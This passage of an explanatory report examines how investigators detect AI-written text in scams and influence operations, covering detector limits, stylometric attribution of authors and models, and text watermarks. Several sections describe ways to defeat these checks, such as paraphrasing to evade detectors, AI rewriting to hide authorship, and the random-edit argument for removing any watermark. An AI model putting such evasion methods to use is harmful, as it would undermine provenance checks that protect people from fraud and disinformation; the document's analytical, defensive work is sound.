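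The labels in the training data limit what a detector like DAMAGE can detect. When software rewrites a person's essay, DAMAGE is meant to classify the result as human, even if the software is a language model. It is meant to detect text that was originally written by AI, which is a narrower category than AI-assisted text.

Rewriting can also leave clues. Some of the 19 tools added invented citations, rows of question marks or nonsensical sentences. When Masrour and colleagues asked a model to choose the more fluent of the original and rewritten versions, it chose the rewritten text 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. Readers may therefore notice disguised text that the software misses.

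Experienced readers can be very accurate. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. Five of the readers often used chatbots for their own writing. The majority vote of these five was wrong about only one article, although they had no special training and some of the AI articles had been through paraphrasing or rewriting. Most of the detectors that Russell and colleagues tested did worse. (One error in 300 is compatible with a true error rate of up to nearly 2%.)

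The readers relied heavily on particular words, which operators can learn to avoid, as the scammers did with em dashes. But the readers also noticed more complex features that are hard to assess with software. Five careful readings are practical for a suspicious policy paper but not for a platform's daily posts, and even an expert would find little evidence in a two-line comment.

### The argument that detection must eventually fail

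Detectors and disguises might keep improving in response to each other indefinitely, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detectors will eventually fail, because models are getting better at writing like people and even the best possible detector cannot tell apart two sources that write alike.

Their argument starts with a measure of how different two sources are. Imagine a list of every possible text. A model produces each text *x* with some probability M(*x*), and people produce it with probability H(*x*). The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the differences:

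TV = ½ × Σ |M(*x*) − H(*x*)|

TV is 0 if the model and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also limits what any detector can do. Whatever set of texts a detector flags, the model's chance of producing a text in that set can exceed the human chance by at most TV. Therefore:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC is also the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the inequality limits the height of the curve at every point, it also limits the area:

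AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank the AI text above the human one at most 68% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, it could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. If human and AI texts are equally common, every detector is wrong at least (1 − TV)/2 of the time, which is 40% here. More training data or a better algorithm can't overcome these limits, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

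The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and they call this assumption the core of their argument. They acknowledge that it is hard to test because there are far too many possible texts to measure TV directly. Their evidence comes from two small experiments. In one, simple neural networks learned an artificial language made of three-token sequences, and the larger networks reproduced it more closely. In the other, the researchers compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the sequences countable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at the order of the groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew.

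This result is weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting words into five groups discards most of the differences between texts, so it gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance, and that limit can fall while the distance itself stays the same. The result also comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to continue web text. Developers now train chatbots further to give answers that users prefer, which can make their prose less like human writing.

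Detection tests provide a more useful lower limit on TV, which must be at least as large as the gap between a detector's true and false positive rates. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages generated from plain requests and flagged no human passages. Allowing for sampling error, TV must be close to 1 for texts of that kind and length. It must be at least about 0.9 for the imitations and about 0.75 for the scientific imitations. The models in that test are far more capable than GPT-2, but their ordinary prose is still easy to tell from human writing.

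Sadasivan and colleagues also expect adversaries to reduce TV deliberately by training models to write like a particular person or group. This is more plausible, and imitation did reduce detection in Epoch AI's test. But a low detection rate doesn't prove that TV is small. The 2.4% result shows that four detectors failed on certain texts, and a better detector might still separate those texts from human writing.

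### When more text helps

An investigator often has more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but pointed out that detection can become more reliable when a detector can examine many samples from the same source, such as a Twitter account. If either a model or a person wrote all the posts, and each post is independent of the others, the TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, provided the TV for a single post is above zero.

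To reach an AUROC of *A* when a single post has a TV of δ, the best possible detector needs a number of posts that grows in proportion to:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − *A*))

Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of posts an investigator needs. Suppose a poor detector flags 60% of AI-made posts and 40% of human ones, so it is wrong about a single post 40% of the time. If an investigator takes the majority verdict on 25 independent posts, the error rate falls to about 15%, and with 101 posts to about 2%. If the detector flags 55% and 45% instead, reaching 2% takes about 400 posts.

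Chakraborty and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect. As Schnell explains, these results are consistent with the impossibility argument. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how detection changes as human and machine writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much text is needed to detect any remaining difference.

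A network of fake accounts may publish thousands of posts, but how much they help with detection depends on how the operators produced them. If 500 accounts publish the same comment, the investigator has only one sample. In one of the Cambodian scams that OpenAI investigated, about six accounts discussed investments in a WhatsApp group, but the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. The messages are therefore closer to a single text than to the writing of six people. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their formula to related samples like these, and found that the number of samples needed for detection rises as the groups of related samples get larger and the samples within them more alike.

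All the posts must also come from the same source. The Israeli network that mass-produced its comments with an AI service probably comes close to meeting this condition, but a romance scam in which a person and a chatbot take turns does not meet it. Switching models halfway through also weakens the calculation.

Investigators need to group accounts without using the detector's scores. They can use posting times, shared infrastructure or other behaviour. If they group accounts because the posts look AI-written, a finding that the group used AI is circular.

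A biased detector can misjudge even a well-chosen set of posts. The formula assumes an ideal detector, one that uses the exact probabilities that the model and the person would write each text. Real detectors learn from examples, and Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language all write differently, and so do different models with different instructions. If a detector mistakes the stiff, formulaic English of human propagandists for AI, a larger sample will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

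Investigators can check for this by running the detector on similar writing that was certainly done without AI, such as posts by the same operators from before 2022, if any exist. They could also build a detector for one narrow kind of text. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that did this for essays from a US graduate admissions test. Their detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. To do the same for an influence operation, investigators would need a collection of human posts on the same subjects and in the same languages.

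### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a detector does not flag a message. With the same symbols as in the formula for a flagged message, the probability that AI made it anyway is:

P(AI-made, given no flag) = *b* × (1 − *t*) / (*b* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*))

In the worst laboratory case, the detector flags 2.4% of AI-made messages (*t*) and 1% of human ones (*f*). If 500 of 10,000 messages are AI-made, it misses 488 of them and correctly clears 9,405 of the 9,500 human messages. Of the 9,893 messages with a clean result, 4.9% are therefore AI-made, so a clean result barely lowers an investigator's initial 5% estimate that a message is AI-made.

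The next table applies the formula to several measured detection rates. The last column is for an investigator who already has other reasons to think AI use is as likely as not.

| Text and detector | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Suspicion after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised English, Pangram 4.1 | 97% | About 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |
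| Imitation of an author, Pangram 3.3.2 | 90% | None | 0.5% | 9% |
| Imitation of scientific writing, Pangram 3.3.2 | 75% | None | 1.3% | 20% |
| Rewritten student essays, GPTZero | 60% | 5% | 2.2% | 30% |
| Rewritten student essays, Binoculars | 28% | 5% | 3.8% | 43% |
| Rewritten text, average of four open detectors | 2.4% | 1% | 4.9% | Almost 50% |

An investigator usually can't tell which row applies, because that depends on whether and how well the operator disguised the text. If half of the AI-made messages were disguised as effectively as in the last row and the rest weren't disguised, a detector would catch about half of them. A clean result would then lower an initial 5% estimate of the chance of AI use only to about 2.6%. An agency that reports finding "no sign of AI" should also give the detection rate for text disguised in the same way. If nobody has measured that rate, the agency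 has no basis for saying that people wrote the messages.

A flag can remain strong evidence even when disguise is common. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human messages and catches only 75% of disguised AI-made ones. If 5% of messages are AI-made, a flagged message still has a 99.7% chance of being AI-made. Flags lose their value only when the detection rate falls close to the false positive rate. If the detector caught 2.4% of disguised messages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, a flag would raise the probability that a message is AI-made from 5% to only 11%.

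## Identifying the author or the model from writing style

Once an investigator knows that AI wrote a message, the message's style can sometimes help show which model produced it or who was using the model. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can be very accurate when there is plenty of text and only a few candidates, none of whom is trying to hide. It is less suited to identifying scammers and propagandists, because they try to hide and many have published little under their own names.

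### Comparing a text with known writing

Every writer has habits, such as a preference for short sentences or a fondness for "however". A single habit can't identify a writer because many people share it, but a combination of several hundred can be distinctive. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) measured 557 features of each text. Of these, 403 were the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "or", which writers need whatever their subject. A program learned each candidate's typical measurements from signed samples, then assigned an unsigned text to the candidate it matched best. Scholars have used similar measurements to study the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous essays from the 18th century that argued for the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve is disputed, and most studies suggest that James Madison wrote them.

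A language model can make the same kind of comparison without a list of features. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others, so an unsigned text was probably written by the author whose model predicts it best.

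Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a text, while authorship verification means checking whether two texts have the same author. An attribution test with a closed list always names one of the candidates, so if police suspect ten people and an eleventh wrote the text, it will wrongly name one of the ten. An open test also allows the answer "none of these", usually by requiring the best match to reach a minimum score. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) points out that most studies assume a closed list, although real cases are often open. If the real author was always on the list when researchers measured a closed test's accuracy, the published figure doesn't reflect the risk of naming the wrong person when the author is missing from the list.

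Verification can reject every candidate, but false matches add up over many comparisons. If a test wrongly matches 1% of pairs of texts by different people, comparing one anonymous letter with the writing of 1,000 innocent people should produce about ten false matches.

### Candidates, length and familiarity

Attribution gets harder as the number of candidate authors grows. The simplest method that Brennan and colleagues tried was right 63% of the time with five candidates and 25% with 40. Their best-known method did much better. Haining and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, and it identified the right author among 45 candidates 83% of the time, using passages of about 500 words. They also cite earlier work that was right 25% of the time with 100,000 candidates, which is far better than guessing.

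Language models can work with much less known writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that used Llama 3 to attribute film reviews and blogs to one of ten candidate authors. Given one sample of known writing, it was right about 85% of the time. Without any samples, a model needs to know the candidates already. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models with candidates identified only by anonymous labels. The best model scored 43% with three authors and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing.

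The newest models can identify many writers from their text. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, without a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because the other 16% of reviews were written by people who had kept their names off the list. For those reviews, a model that followed the instruction to choose from the list would always name the wrong person.

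A model's ability to identify an author depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has seen. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum during the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not been active there. Newly created propaganda accounts and scammers who have never published anything are much more like the second group. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so such an answer is a useful lead, though about one in eight would name the wrong person.

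Short texts are also harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test of matching texts by the same author, the best system put a correct match among its top five for 19% of short texts and 54% of the longest ones.

### Writers who hide or imitate a style

Most early research on stylometry assumed that writers were not trying to mislead anyone. Brennan and colleagues tested that assumption, first with 12 volunteers and then with 45 people they recruited online. This work began what researchers now call adversarial stylometry. Each of the 45 supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words, one in which they tried to hide their own style and one in which they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy after reading a sample of *The Road*. None was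 a professional writer, and the task took about an hour.

When writers hid their style, two of the three methods did no better than guessing, and the third did only somewhat better. When writers imitated McCarthy, the programs named him as the author up to 67% of the time, depending on the method. Brennan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on stylometry in a sensitive case unless there is almost no chance that the writer altered their style.

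However, the experiment compared disguised essays on a set topic with undisguised writing on other topics, and a change of topic can lower accuracy by itself. Haining and colleagues recruited new writers and randomly assigned some of them to write the essay without disguise. They found that the original study had overstated the effect, but disguise still worked. With ten candidate authors, either kind of disguise reduced accuracy to around 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

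Desai and colleagues had a language model reword texts to make their authors harder to recognise. Before rewording, two models could each name the author of about 41% of a set of private peer reviews, and this fell to about 15% afterward. On scientific papers, the better model's rate fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because a paper's subject helps to identify its authors. Well-known writers also remained easy to recognise. For 34 stories by authors the model knew very well, it named the right author for 32 before rewording and an average of 27.5 afterward.

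The average effect of AI rewriting can be misleading for an individual suspect. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting hid some people's style well and barely affected others'. When GPT-4 reworded the texts, one person's verification score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, while another's stayed at 0.90.

Imitating another writer seems to be harder than hiding who wrote a text. Zeng and Nini (2026) asked GPT-4o to write like particular people, but the imitations did not pass established verification methods (*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*). *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) contrasts this result with more elaborate attacks, which succeeded up to 92% of the time at hiding an author and up to 78% at impersonating one. Those are the attackers' best results,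 so a typical operator would probably do worse.

Newer models can imitate some people from memory. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, without showing it any examples, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the intended target at least once for 45% of the 166 users it knew and could recognise from their real comments, and for none of the 149 users it neither knew nor recognised. This means that the people easiest to identify by style are also the easiest to frame, so a match with a prominent writer needs support from other evidence. The result doesn't show that the imitations would fool a person or another program.

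*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that repeated imitation can partly restore a writing style that a model has hidden. Investigators can't safely use this method to identify an author, though, because having a model imitate a suspect could itself make the text match the suspect's style.

### Recognising a model

Language models also have distinctive writing styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the main experiment on model attribution, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

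Word choice provides much of the evidence for which model wrote a text. A classifier trained on answers without punctuation or formatting was still right 95.1% of the time, and also shuffling the words reduced this only to 88.9%. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

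Two studies from October 2026 measured how much of this accuracy remains in harder conditions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Sun and colleagues on five model families, using texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained simpler classifiers to identify which of eight models wrote a text, then altered the texts.

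| Test | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five known chatbots | 97% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues, the same method on known versions of five families | 99.6% | 20% |
| New versions of those families | 72% | 20% |
| New versions and new kinds of text | 65% | 20% |
| Modarres and colleagues, eight known models | 81% | 12.5% |
| After another model paraphrased the whole text | 72% | 12.5% |
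| After paraphrasing and removal of surface features | 56% | 12.5% |
| The same, with only 50 words | 22–27% | 12.5% |

Ko and colleagues also built their own method, which raised accuracy from 65% to 74% in their hardest condition. Its answer was still wrong about one time in four, even though the right model family was always among the options.

The results for rewritten text depend on knowledge that an investigator is unlikely to have. Sun and colleagues still got 91% accuracy after another model had paraphrased the answers and 92% after it had translated them into Chinese, though only 58% after it had summarised them. But they trained a new classifier each time on text that the same model had rewritten in the same way. An investigator would first have to find out which model did the rewriting and then collect thousands of examples.

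How reliably a model can be identified also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind 95% of texts that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of texts in which the model had rewritten something it was given. The existing wording limits how much of the model's own style appears. A post that an operator writes and a chatbot polishes is therefore harder to trace to a model than one the chatbot writes entirely. Identification is also harder when the language changes. A classifier trained on English answers was right about 39% of the time on Chinese answers and 35% on Persian ones.

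### Models that are not on the list

A closed list of candidates is especially misleading for identifying models, because new ones appear every month and anyone can modify an open-weight one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier, which had no "unknown" option, assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can also change the model's apparent identity. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different open-weight models on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterward, where guessing would score 50%. When they instead trained two copies of one model, each on the output of a different model, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Style therefore tends to reveal the source of the text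 a model was trained on, which may not be the company whose model the operator used.

Many newer models have probably learned from the leading companies' output. Desai and colleagues asked several models to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list to choose from. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

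These errors can undermine a seemingly reliable result. Suppose half of an operation's posts come from Claude and half from Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 would attribute nearly all the Claude posts to Claude, but also at least 89% of the Kimi posts, so only about 53% of its "Claude" answers would be right. If investigators asked Anthropic about the misattributed Kimi posts, the company would have no record of them.

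Letting a method answer "none of these" only partly prevents wrong attributions. Ko and colleagues trained their method on GPT, Claude and Gemini and let it reject texts that resembled none of them. It rejected 68% and 75% of the texts from two unrelated models and attributed the rest to a wrong family. It rejected almost no texts from seven recent models outside the three families, and matched 85% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Claude. K2.6 may resemble Claude most, which is what Ko and colleagues were measuring, but Claude did not write those texts. In the other study, Fable 5.2 could name any company, and it correctly named Kimi's maker for 77% of K2.6's texts.

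### Fifty accounts with one style

If fifty accounts commenting on the same election all sound alike, one person may be writing for all of them. Brennan and colleagues quote a former WikiLeaks spokesman, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, who wrote that stylometry would have revealed that two people had written all the organisation's press releases and correspondence. But fifty people using the same chatbot might also sound alike.

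Comparing every pair among fifty accounts takes 1,225 comparisons. If the test wrongly matches 1% of pairs, about 12 pairs will match even when fifty unrelated people wrote the posts, so a few matches mean little. If nearly all the pairs match, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, but the accounts may still have different writers. The 1% error rate comes from people who wrote without AI, and a shared model could make most of the pairs match.

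| Explanation | What the posts should look like | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | The same small habits everywhere, including hurried replies and posts from before chatbots | Shared devices or logins, and a posting schedule that one person could keep |
| One model, many writers | Similar to unrelated people's posts from the same model, but different from each other wherever people typed for themselves | Separate devices and separate accounts with the provider |
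| One prompt | The same arguments in the same order, and more alike than the model's other texts on the subject | The prompt itself, in a provider's records or a leaked document |
| Deliberate imitation | Close to the style of a known person or group | Drafts or requests that name the target, and no technical link to the target's own accounts |

When fifty accounts post about an election in a similar style, the most useful step is to collect texts for comparison. Investigators can gather posts about the election from unrelated accounts and have the suspected model write about it with many different prompts. If the fifty accounts' posts are no more alike than the model's texts, a shared model is enough to explain the similarity. If they are much more alike, the accounts probably also share a prompt, a writer or a script.

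Modarres and colleagues show why the effects of a prompt and a model are easy to confuse. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and a classifier used these numbers to identify which of eight models wrote the answer 66% of the time. They then removed the prompt's effect by subtracting the average of all eight models' numbers for the same prompt, and accuracy rose to 84%. To do the same, an investigator would need to know the prompt and run it on every candidate model.

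Older posts can help distinguish a shared writer from a shared model. If the accounts sounded different in 2021 and alike in 2026, a model probably explains the change, unless the accounts changed hands in between. Timing can also rule out one person typing every reply by hand, for example if forty accounts reply to forty different people within a minute. One person could still be posting those replies with automated software.

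Fifty accounts that post in the same style might be run by one operator using one model and one prompt, or by fifty employees whose manager gave them all the same prompt. The posts could be identical in both cases. Only evidence about the people and their accounts, such as logins, payments or work instructions, would show how many people were involved.

### When AI hides the person using it

Rewriting a text with AI can make the AI use obvious but the user harder to identify, because it replaces the person's writing habits with the model's. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews collected by Desai and colleagues as AI-generated. The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those, while Claude Opus 5.5 identified 28% of the reviewers for the rest. The reviewers who used AI may also have been less well known, which would explain part of the gap. But that can't explain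 why accuracy fell from 41% to 15% on the private reviews, because those were the same texts before and after rewording.

The loss of evidence is easy to express in terms of odds. Suppose police have two equally likely suspects, A and B:

odds of A over B after reading the text = odds before × P(style, if A wrote it) / P(style, if B wrote it)

Suppose the police start out considering suspects A and B equally likely to have written a text. If its style is 20 times as likely from A as from B, the odds become 20 to 1, which is a 95% probability that A wrote it. If a chatbot's rewriting reduces that ratio to 2, the probability is only 67%. If both suspects use the same chatbot and nothing of their own style remains, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, even if the police are certain that AI wrote the text.

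A writer's knowledge and sources can remain in a text after it is reworded. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Propagandists are unlikely to cite themselves, but they may reuse the same links, repeat a factual error or leave in a foreign word, as the International Burke Institute did with *svetofor*. These clues are more likely to point to a language, a source or a shared script than to a particular person.

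## Watermarks in text

Style can mislead an investigator because one model can learn to write like another. A watermark is stronger evidence because the provider builds a pattern into its model's word choices and keeps the key needed to check for it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" would work equally well as the next word, and a model normally uses a random number to choose between such options. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the text's many small word choices follow it.

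The key also avoids the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for ordinary detectors, because a model's prose could match human writing perfectly and still carry a watermark. However, a checker needs a fair amount of text to find the watermark, and editing weakens it.

### Counting green words

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, the software does the following before each new word:

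1. It combines the key with the previous word to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It slightly raises the model's scores for all the green words.
4. It draws the next word from the adjusted probabilities.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green. When only one word makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the model picks it whatever its colour, because the adjustment is too small to change the choice.

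To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words. This doesn't require the model itself. A person writing without the key will pick green words only about as often as chance predicts. If a text has *T* words, *G* of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test score is:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when *z* is above 4, which should happen for only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

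Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the watermark makes 70% of the model's words green. A 200-word text then has 140 green words, compared with the 100 expected by chance, so *z* = 40/√50, or about 5.7. If someone rewrites the text until only 55% of the words are green, *z* falls to 1.4. An unedited 25-word message with 70% green words has a *z* of only 2.0.

| Text | Average *z* | Unmarked texts that score as high | Marked texts caught with *z* above 4 | Caught with 1% false positives |
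|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, 70% green | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 words, 55% green | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 25 words, 70% green | 2.0 | About 1 in 44 | 1% | 34% |

The figures in the last two columns are calculated as if each word were an independent draw, which is only approximately true of real text. By these figures, a watermark helps little with short messages. Even a checker who accepts 1% false positives would miss about two thirds of the watermarked 25-word messages.

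When half the vocabulary is green, the formula simplifies to *z* = 2(*p* − 0.5)√*T*, where *p* is the green share. A text needs about 100 words for an average score of 4 if it is 70% green, and about 1,600 if it is 55% green.

An investigator can therefore combine messages. Ten different 25-word messages from one account, each 70% green, would together score about 6.3. If a person typed half of them, the green share would fall to about 60% and the score to 3.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated word sequence only once, so copies of the same message add nothing to the score. Otherwise, a person who keeps using a phrase that happens to be green could trigger a false alarm.

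In their main test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small open model to continue news articles for 200 tokens. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the checker caught 98.4% of them with *z* above 4. The texts it missed were mostly ones with few plausible choices for each next word, such as passages the model had memorized. A scammer's payment instructions or a list of account details would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

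### Tournament sampling

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each word through a knockout tournament. In a version with three rounds, the software first draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It then uses the watermarking key and the previous four tokens to compute three hidden scores for each word, each 0 or 1. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher first score wins each pairing. The second score decides the next round, and the third decides the final. Ties are settled at random, and the winner becomes the next word.

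To check a text, someone with the key works out the hidden scores of all its words and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. A watermark raises the average because, in a match between two different words, both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner scores 1 three times out of four. A match between two copies of the same word adds no signal. These matches are more common in later rounds, so each extra round helps less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

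With two candidates per match, the tournament doesn't change the probability of any word when averaged over all possible random numbers. The green-list method does change these probabilities, which can make the prose worse. Google tested SynthID-Text's effect on quality using about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some marked and some not. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both within chance variation. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference.

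At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts of a given length than the leading competing method that also preserves text quality. Its advantage was greatest when the model had fewer plausible words to choose from. It also worked about equally well across languages, which would help with foreign influence operations because ordinary detectors tend to do worse outside English. But Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

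### What editing, translation and rewriting do to a mark

Each word's colour or hidden score depends on the words before it, so changing one word also disrupts the check on the next few. The watermark signal can therefore weaken much faster than it would if each edit affected only one word.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes test results that OpenAI published in October 2026 for its watermark, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics, where word choice is more constrained. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

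Outside tests also found large drops in detection. *DMark* (2025) tested watermarks on diffusion models, which may choose a word before choosing the previous one. This puts the green-list method at a disadvantage even before the text is altered. After random corruption of 20% of the tokens, it caught only 26% to 35% of the texts. A watermark designed for diffusion models still caught 83% to 88%, but only 51% after another language model had rewritten the text.

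In *TTMark* (2026), adding another signal to SynthID-Text improved detection after another model had edited 30% of each passage. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detection rose by 13.3 percentage points for rephrased text and 12.3 points for text translated into another language and back. SynthID-Text alone must therefore have missed at least 13% of the rephrased texts and 12% of the translated ones, and probably more, since the improved version is unlikely to have caught everything.

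| Change to the text | Watermark | False positive rate | Marked texts still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 200 tokens | textGrain | 1% | About 80% |
| A quarter of the words changed | textGrain | 1% | 17% |
| 20% of tokens corrupted | Green list, on a diffusion model | 5% or less | 26–35% |
| 20% of tokens corrupted | *DMark*'s best method | 5% or less | 83–88% |
| 30% of the passage rephrased | SynthID-Text | 0.1% | At most 87% |
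| 30% of the passage translated and back | SynthID-Text | 0.1% | At most 88% |
| Rewritten by another model | *DMark*'s best method | 5% or less | 51% |

The watermarks cannot be ranked from these rows, because the texts, models and edits differed. *DMark* and *TTMark* each promote a new method, so their developers had a reason to choose tests on which older methods do badly.

The false positive rates may not hold for edited text either. Researchers usually set a threshold using ordinary unmarked text and then edit only the marked texts. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that paraphrasing and translation may also shift the scores of unmarked text. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked English texts might flag a higher or lower share of them after someone translates them into German.

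Long documents can keep a detectable mark through much heavier changes. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested a purpose-built detector on texts of 1,500 tokens. After eight rounds of rewriting, which severely damaged the text, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning it would score a marked text above an unmarked one 91% of the time. This fits the green-list arithmetic, in which a length of 1,600 words can make up for a green share of only 55%. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still have a low detection rate at 1% false positives, and few scam messages run to 1,500 tokens.

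Translation was one reason OpenAI held back an earlier watermark. In August 2024, The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI considered the method effective against paraphrasing but weak against translation and rewriting by another model, which made it "trivial" to get around. OpenAI also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Two years later, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still described text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".

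### The argument that any watermark can be removed

Better designs might make watermarks harder to remove, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no design can stop a determined attacker. They distinguish weak watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of edits, from strong ones, which nobody with limited computing power can remove without noticeably damaging the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. The argument runs as follows:

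1. A request usually has many good answers. If a watermark rarely produces false positives, only a small share of those answers can carry it.
2. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer as the original. (This is the quality assumption.)
3. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other within a reasonable time. (This is the mixing assumption.)
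4. An attacker who keeps making changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, will therefore end up at a more or less random good answer.
5. Since few good answers carry the mark, this one probably doesn't.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermark, and the new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. For example, a student who wants an unmarked essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

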